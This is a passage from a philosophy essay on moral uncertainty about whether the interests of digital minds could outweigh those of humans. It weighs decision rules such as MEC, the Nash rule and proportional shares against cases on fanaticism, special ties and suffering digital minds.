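Building a majority of minds never to reconsider the 0.01% share would also conflict with Bostrom and Shulman's advice against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that would remove the will to reverse them. A less entrenched option would be to guarantee humans a fixed amount of resources and leave the rest of the division open to revision. On a linear impartial theory, the value given up for this guarantee would shrink as a fraction of the total as the total grew. But if digital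 minds became efficient enough, an MEC agent would still want to take the guaranteed resources back.

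## Whether it is a mistake for human interests to be outweighed

A guaranteed minimum for humans is worth defending only if it would be wrong for digital minds to take it. In the standard case the decision-maker is 90% sure that human interests come first, so if she gives digital minds everything, she is 90% sure that she is doing wrong. She may still be choosing well, as Susan does when she splits her vial between two patients, even though Susan is certain that she is not doing what is best. A critic of swamping has to show either that an impartial theory deserves much less than 10% credence, or that a person who gives it 10% should not act on it at humans' expense.

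### The case that outweighing can be right

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky state two principles that underlie impartiality. *Substrate non-discrimination* holds that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. *Ontogeny non-discrimination* extends this to beings that differ only in how they came to exist. Most people already accept something like it for humans, since they don't think a child has lower moral status because she was conceived in a laboratory.

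These principles cover only beings that are alike in function and experience, and equal status does not mean an equal share of resources. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also allow that someone who creates an artificial mind may owe it more than she owes other artificial minds, as a parent does with her own child. But under an impartial theory, equal status is enough for the interests of digital minds to outweigh those of humans, because digital minds can be copied cheaply and so could greatly outnumber us.

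*The Rebugnant Conclusion*, by the philosopher Jeff Sebo (2023), assumes classical utilitarianism, a form of total utilitarianism that measures welfare by pleasure and pain. The title plays on Derek Parfit's *repugnant conclusion*, the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small one with excellent lives. In Sebo's version, the vast population is ants and the small one is humans. If the ants would have more pleasure in total than the humans, a utilitarian should choose the ants, other things being equal.

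Sebo extends this to beings that probably feel nothing. Nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons, have a very low chance of being sentient, but there are so many of them that their expected welfare could still exceed ours. Sebo calls this *Pascal's bugging*. He thinks that in the far future the main candidates for exceeding our welfare will be artificial minds, because a network of solar-powered computers could probably hold many more happy minds than any number of habitable planets. He expects the best future population to be either many more beings that are much smaller than us or far fewer that are much larger.

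Most people find it absurd that human interests could be outweighed. Sebo replies that we should expect to find it absurd even if it is true, given our self-interest, our attachment to our own species and our poor feel for large numbers. He also argues that a future full of humans would look like a repugnant conclusion to a few enormous minds, and like a utility monster to a great many tiny ones.

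Sebo would not overturn present priorities soon, because nobody knows how to give insects good lives and because humanity has to survive if it is to fill the future with happy minds. The second reason protects humans only as caretakers, so it stops applying when they are no longer useful. Sebo also assumes utilitarianism only for simplicity and recommends a more pluralistic morality in practice. His argument therefore shows how much could follow from an impartial theory but leaves open how much credence such a theory deserves.

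History may be a better reason to doubt that human interests should take priority. Dominant groups have usually found their own priority obvious. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the Confederacy, called the inequality of black and white people the cornerstone of his new government. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) mention in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that American doctors in the 1970s often doubted that even human babies felt pain and operated on them without anaesthesia. A doctor who thought there was only a 10% chance that babies felt pain would have done much better to weigh the stakes than to act on the view she found most probable.

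The record of past moral exclusions is a biased sample, though, because the exclusions we remember are the ones we now regret. People have also erred in the other direction, by killing other people to please gods who, as far as anyone can tell, gained nothing from it. A society that gave up its own welfare for machines that feel nothing would repeat that error.

### The case for human priority

Bernard Williams denied that favouring humans is like racism. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, he observed that racists rarely give "he is white" as their only reason. They claim some further difference, in intelligence or character, that is false or irrelevant. "She is a human being", by contrast, needs no further support as a reason to help someone. Williams also thought that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. Humans can therefore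 put humans first without believing that they matter more from a cosmic point of view.

Bernard Williams imagined benevolent and far-sighted aliens who study us and conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought that a human who helped them out of respect for their impartiality would have missed the relevant question, which is whose side she is on. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use an alien for the opposite purpose. Their alien has our science and our range of ethical views, and has to balance the interests of everything on Earth that might be sentient. They doubt that it would give humans anything like the priority we give ourselves.

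Williams is right that a being with no attachments is not obviously a better judge of what attached beings should do. But loyalty alone doesn't explain why it should extend to the whole species and no further. A racist's position would be no better if he dropped his false claims and appealed only to loyalty to his own people. Loyalty also can't guide a government that answers to both human and digital citizens, since they are on different sides. And even if loyalty justifies refusing to help aliens remove us, that doesn't show it justifies insisting on 90% of all resources for humans.

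A related defence appeals to special ties. Parents may favour their children, and states their citizens, without denying that others matter equally. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on animal sentience, suggested in an article on Gandhi's animal ethics that such duties of care might extend to all humanity. Birch (2026), in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, largely accepts a critic's objection that they do not realistically extend beyond a person's personal and professional relationships with particular individuals. If so, ties to one's children don't create a special tie to the whole species. Special ties may also extend to digital minds, which could be people's colleagues and companions, and which humans will have made.

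Birch's discussion of insects raises a difficulty for rights as well. A single insect threatens nobody's health or food supply. A minor human interest cannot override a robust right, so anyone who allows people to kill insects because of the damage they do together is not treating each insect as having such a right. Birch concludes that individual insects do not have robust rights. Digital minds would pose the same problem. Each copy might need so little energy that no human would miss it, and only the total would threaten us. If every copy had a robust right to its energy, humans could not deny any copy that energy on the grounds that the total was too large. Human interests could then give way even if nobody added up welfare.

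The last defence is that if a principle implies humanity should make way for ants or server farms, this is evidence that the principle may be false. In a comment on a 2025 blog post with the same title as the review, Schwitzgebel says there is a case for a principled conservatism in the tradition of Edmund Burke, who distrusted sweeping reform, and for caution about disturbing what is already good. Such caution would favour existing humans over digital minds that nobody has made yet, but it would also favour good digital lives once they existed.

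### Three books that stop short of the conclusion

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's article reviews Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*, Sebo's *The Moral Circle* and *Animals, Robots, Gods* by the anthropologist Webb Keane. They open with two arguments from familiar premises. The first argument's premises are that the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for pleasure and pain, and that many insects have at least a millionth of the human capacity. With about 10¹⁹ insects alive, that would make them equivalent to 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the human population. The second argument's premises are that beings that match humans in their capacity for conscious deliberation deserve at least equal rights, and that AI systems will soon have that capacity. Utilitarians tend to accept the first argument's moral premise, and many of their opponents accept the second's.

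Birch's book starts from a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, which he defines as suffering caused by an indefensible activity or by a lack of proportionate precautions. The duty covers *sentience candidates*, beings for which the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility. He includes all adult insects, as well as AI systems with certain computational features. Citizens' panels would decide which precautions are proportionate.

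The reviewers think the result stays moderate mainly because of the panels. London kills huge numbers of insects and other animals every year, but no panel of humans would vote to raze it. If each species instead had seats in proportion to its numbers, its probability of sentience and its degree of sentience, insects would have about a hundred seats for every human one, assuming they were 10% likely to have a millionth of human sentience. The reviewers argue that nothing in Birch's principles obviously justifies giving humans a larger share.

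The reviewers also find his appeal to caution ambiguous. Banning a kind of fishing could be the cautious choice because the fish might feel pain, but so could allowing it, because people's livelihoods depend on it. If humans outrank fish because human minds are more sophisticated, then a more sophisticated AI would outrank humans, unless the only threshold that matters happens to lie just below us, an assumption they call "suspiciously self-serving".

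In *The Moral Circle*, Sebo treats four views as having a real chance of being true:

- AI systems and insects, and perhaps even microbes, matter morally for their own sake.
- All beings that matter morally have an equal stake in life.
- Welfare adds up across individuals.
- Equal interests count equally, whatever the species, material, place or time.

If all four are true and a runaway trolley is heading for two ants, it seems we should divert it onto a human stranger. Sebo avoids such results by pointing to special relationships, to our greater ability to help those nearby, and to policies that benefit both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming. He accepts that in the long run humans might have a duty to spend most of their resources on nonhumans.

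The reviewers reply that if the interests of insects and fish vastly outweigh ours, the world is full of atrocities, and advising people to prioritise themselves somewhat less is like advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often. This seems unfair to someone who thinks each of the four views may be true. Four independent claims with 56% credence each have a joint credence of about 10%, and the rival methods for handling moral uncertainty differ on how far a 10% credence should move a person. Sebo needs such a method to justify his mild advice, and the reviewers are right that he does not supply one.

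Keane argues more from cultures than from principles. People have long had ways of relating to beings close to human, such as animals and gods, and he expects them to adapt these to AI. Some may come to see AI systems as gods, since they seem to know everything and nobody can explain how they work. He thinks cultures should differ in how they respond. The reviewers see radical possibilities here too, because a devoted culture could put the interests of its AI systems above human ones. Keane proposes no such change and warns against meddling reformers. The reviewers object that a culture can thrive by its own standards while wronging some of those within it, so it still matters whether an AI system feels anything.

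They agree that if any of several common views about the basis of moral standing is right, recent science puts human priority under serious threat. But one is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather replace or qualify those views. Their article thus supports taking an impartial theory seriously, but it gives no reason to raise one's credence in such a theory from 10% to 50%, or to lower it to one in a million.

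### The price of refusing

Even if we settled on a credence of 10%, we would still have to decide how to act on it. Ruling out fanaticism also has a drawback, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. God has given a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

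On a *reckless* rule, however small the chance of winning a prize, a large enough prize can justify giving up any sure good for that chance. On a *timid* rule, there is some point at which no increase in the prize makes up for a tiny loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every rule is reckless, timid or *intransitive*. On an intransitive rule, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

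Timidity can cause problems even when probabilities are not tiny. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. Engineers could alter it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. This is plainly an improvement. A second alteration would raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998, which is another improvement. After a thousand such steps, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every step is an improvement, the final machine is better than the original. But a timid rule could rank it below the original because the chance of saving anyone has fallen by a tenth of a percentage point, however many lives were at stake.

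The devil's last offers, like Pascal's Mugging, involve far smaller probabilities than the standard case. The ticket's probability falls to 10% after about 2,300 of the 50,000 swaps. A person could consistently refuse all gambles on one chance in a trillion and still act on one chance in ten. Avoiding fanaticism is therefore no reason to protect humans from a theory with 10% credence. Protecting them at every value of K requires the stronger claim that no stakes are high enough to matter at that credence.

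That claim has a serious drawback. Suppose credence in the impartial theory starts near 100%, where digital minds get everything, and then falls in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, while K rises tenfold at each step. If humans get everything once credence reaches 10%, there must be some step at which the small loss of credence outweighs the tenfold increase in K. That step is at 50% under my favourite theory and the highest median, and also under equal variance if both theories are linear. Digital minds then get everything at 50.1% and nothing at 49.9%, even if a trillion times as much is at stake for them at 49.9%.

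The Nash rule and Proportionality avoid this cliff, since on linear theories the digital share falls smoothly as credence falls. But they are just as unresponsive in another way, because at 10% credence no increase in K gives digital minds 11% of the budget. Someone who thinks K is meaningless can answer that the rules pass up no gain here. This answer is less convincing if K rises because digital minds have become more efficient, since the stakes have then grown on the impartial theory's own scale.

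Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a morally uncertain person may be unable to remain cautious about prizes. Suppose her preferences and all the theories she finds possible obey expected utility theory, and she never goes against those theories when they all agree. If even one of them is reckless, as total utilitarianism is about creating good lives, then she must be reckless too. The proof uses the same theorem by Harsanyi that Hänni and Popper apply to single decisions.

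The theorem gives every theory a positive weight but does not fix its size, which limits what the result implies for dividing resources. If giving the budget to humans adds 0.9 to the decision-maker's total, and giving it to digital minds adds K/10,000, humans keep everything until K passes 9,000. She counts as reckless because a large enough K would change her decision, but she may never face one that large. So the theorem rules out protection for humans that holds at every possible K, but not protection that holds at every K she will actually face.

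Some philosophers would give up the formal rules instead. Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, a response to Beckstead and Thomas, that people may set decision theory aside without being irrational when it leads to paradox, as they did for most of history. That seems reasonable when the prize is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. It is much harder to argue that decision theory fails at K = 1,000, an ordinary number.

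Recklessness could harm digital minds too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that nobody can achieve infinite value. They must divide vast resources between building a finite utopia and searching for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably devote nearly everything to the search until they are completely certain that it is hopeless, which may never happen. A digital civilisation that had displaced humans by this reasoning could give up its own happiness in the same way.

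### Choosing a method for its result

The decision-maker started out unsure whether humans come first. If she rejects MEC because humans lose under it, and then looks for a rule under which they don't, she seems to have answered that question before applying any method to it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's advice to pick whichever disagreement point gives satisfactory verdicts is open to the same objection.

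Her defence is that philosophers test every rule by judging its verdicts. MacAskill and colleagues treat Susan's case as evidence against picking the option most likely to be right, and Baker treats the case of Singer and Dudeism as evidence against normalization. If those judgments are evidence, so is the judgment that humanity should not lose everything to a view the decision-maker thinks 90% likely to be false. I think this defence succeeds in principle. It is less clear how much weight the judgment deserves, since the people making it stand to gain from it and Sebo's list of biases applies to them. But a judgment can be right even when it benefits the people making it, as when slaves judged that slavery was wrong.

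A fairer test keeps the structure of the case but changes who stands to lose. Suppose a slaveholder has 90% credence that slaves' interests count for little and 10% that they count equally, and that much more is at stake if they count equally. The slaves get nothing under My Favourite Theory and a tenth of the resources under Proportionality. Few people today would defend either result. Even if the slaveholder's real fault is his 90% credence, which no method can repair, nobody deciding about digital minds can be sure that their own credences are any better.

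Reversing the roles also counts against MEC. If digital rulers were 90% sure that digital interests come first and 10% sure of a theory on which humans have a thousand times as much at stake, MEC would require them to give humans everything and keep nothing for themselves. Many humans would think the rulers owed them a great deal, but not that the rulers ought to perish for them. Discomfort with total loss therefore isn't just self-interest, and it counts against a rule that leaves either side with nothing.

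The methods that protect humans also need testing on cases where digital minds are suffering. Suppose existing digital minds are in misery, which the impartial theory values at −1,000. Relieving all of it would take a fifth of the budget, and relieving half would take a tenth. Spending more than a fifth on them would do no further good. The credences are still 10% and 90%.

| Method | Misery relieved, linear | Misery relieved, satiable |
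|---|---|---|
| MEC | All | All |
| My favourite theory, or the highest median | None | None |
| Equal variance, options spread evenly | None | All |
| Nash rule, from the worst outcomes | Half | All |
| Shares proportional to credence | Half | Half |

A limit on how bad things can get would not justify leaving the misery in place. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such limits, because additional years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) also defines fanaticism to include sacrifices that slightly lower the chance of an extreme disaster. But here the chance is one in ten, so relieving the misery does not require fanaticism. On the satiable version, relieving all of it would deprive humans of about three millionths of the value they could ever have. My Favourite Theory and the highest median would rule out even that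 sacrifice.
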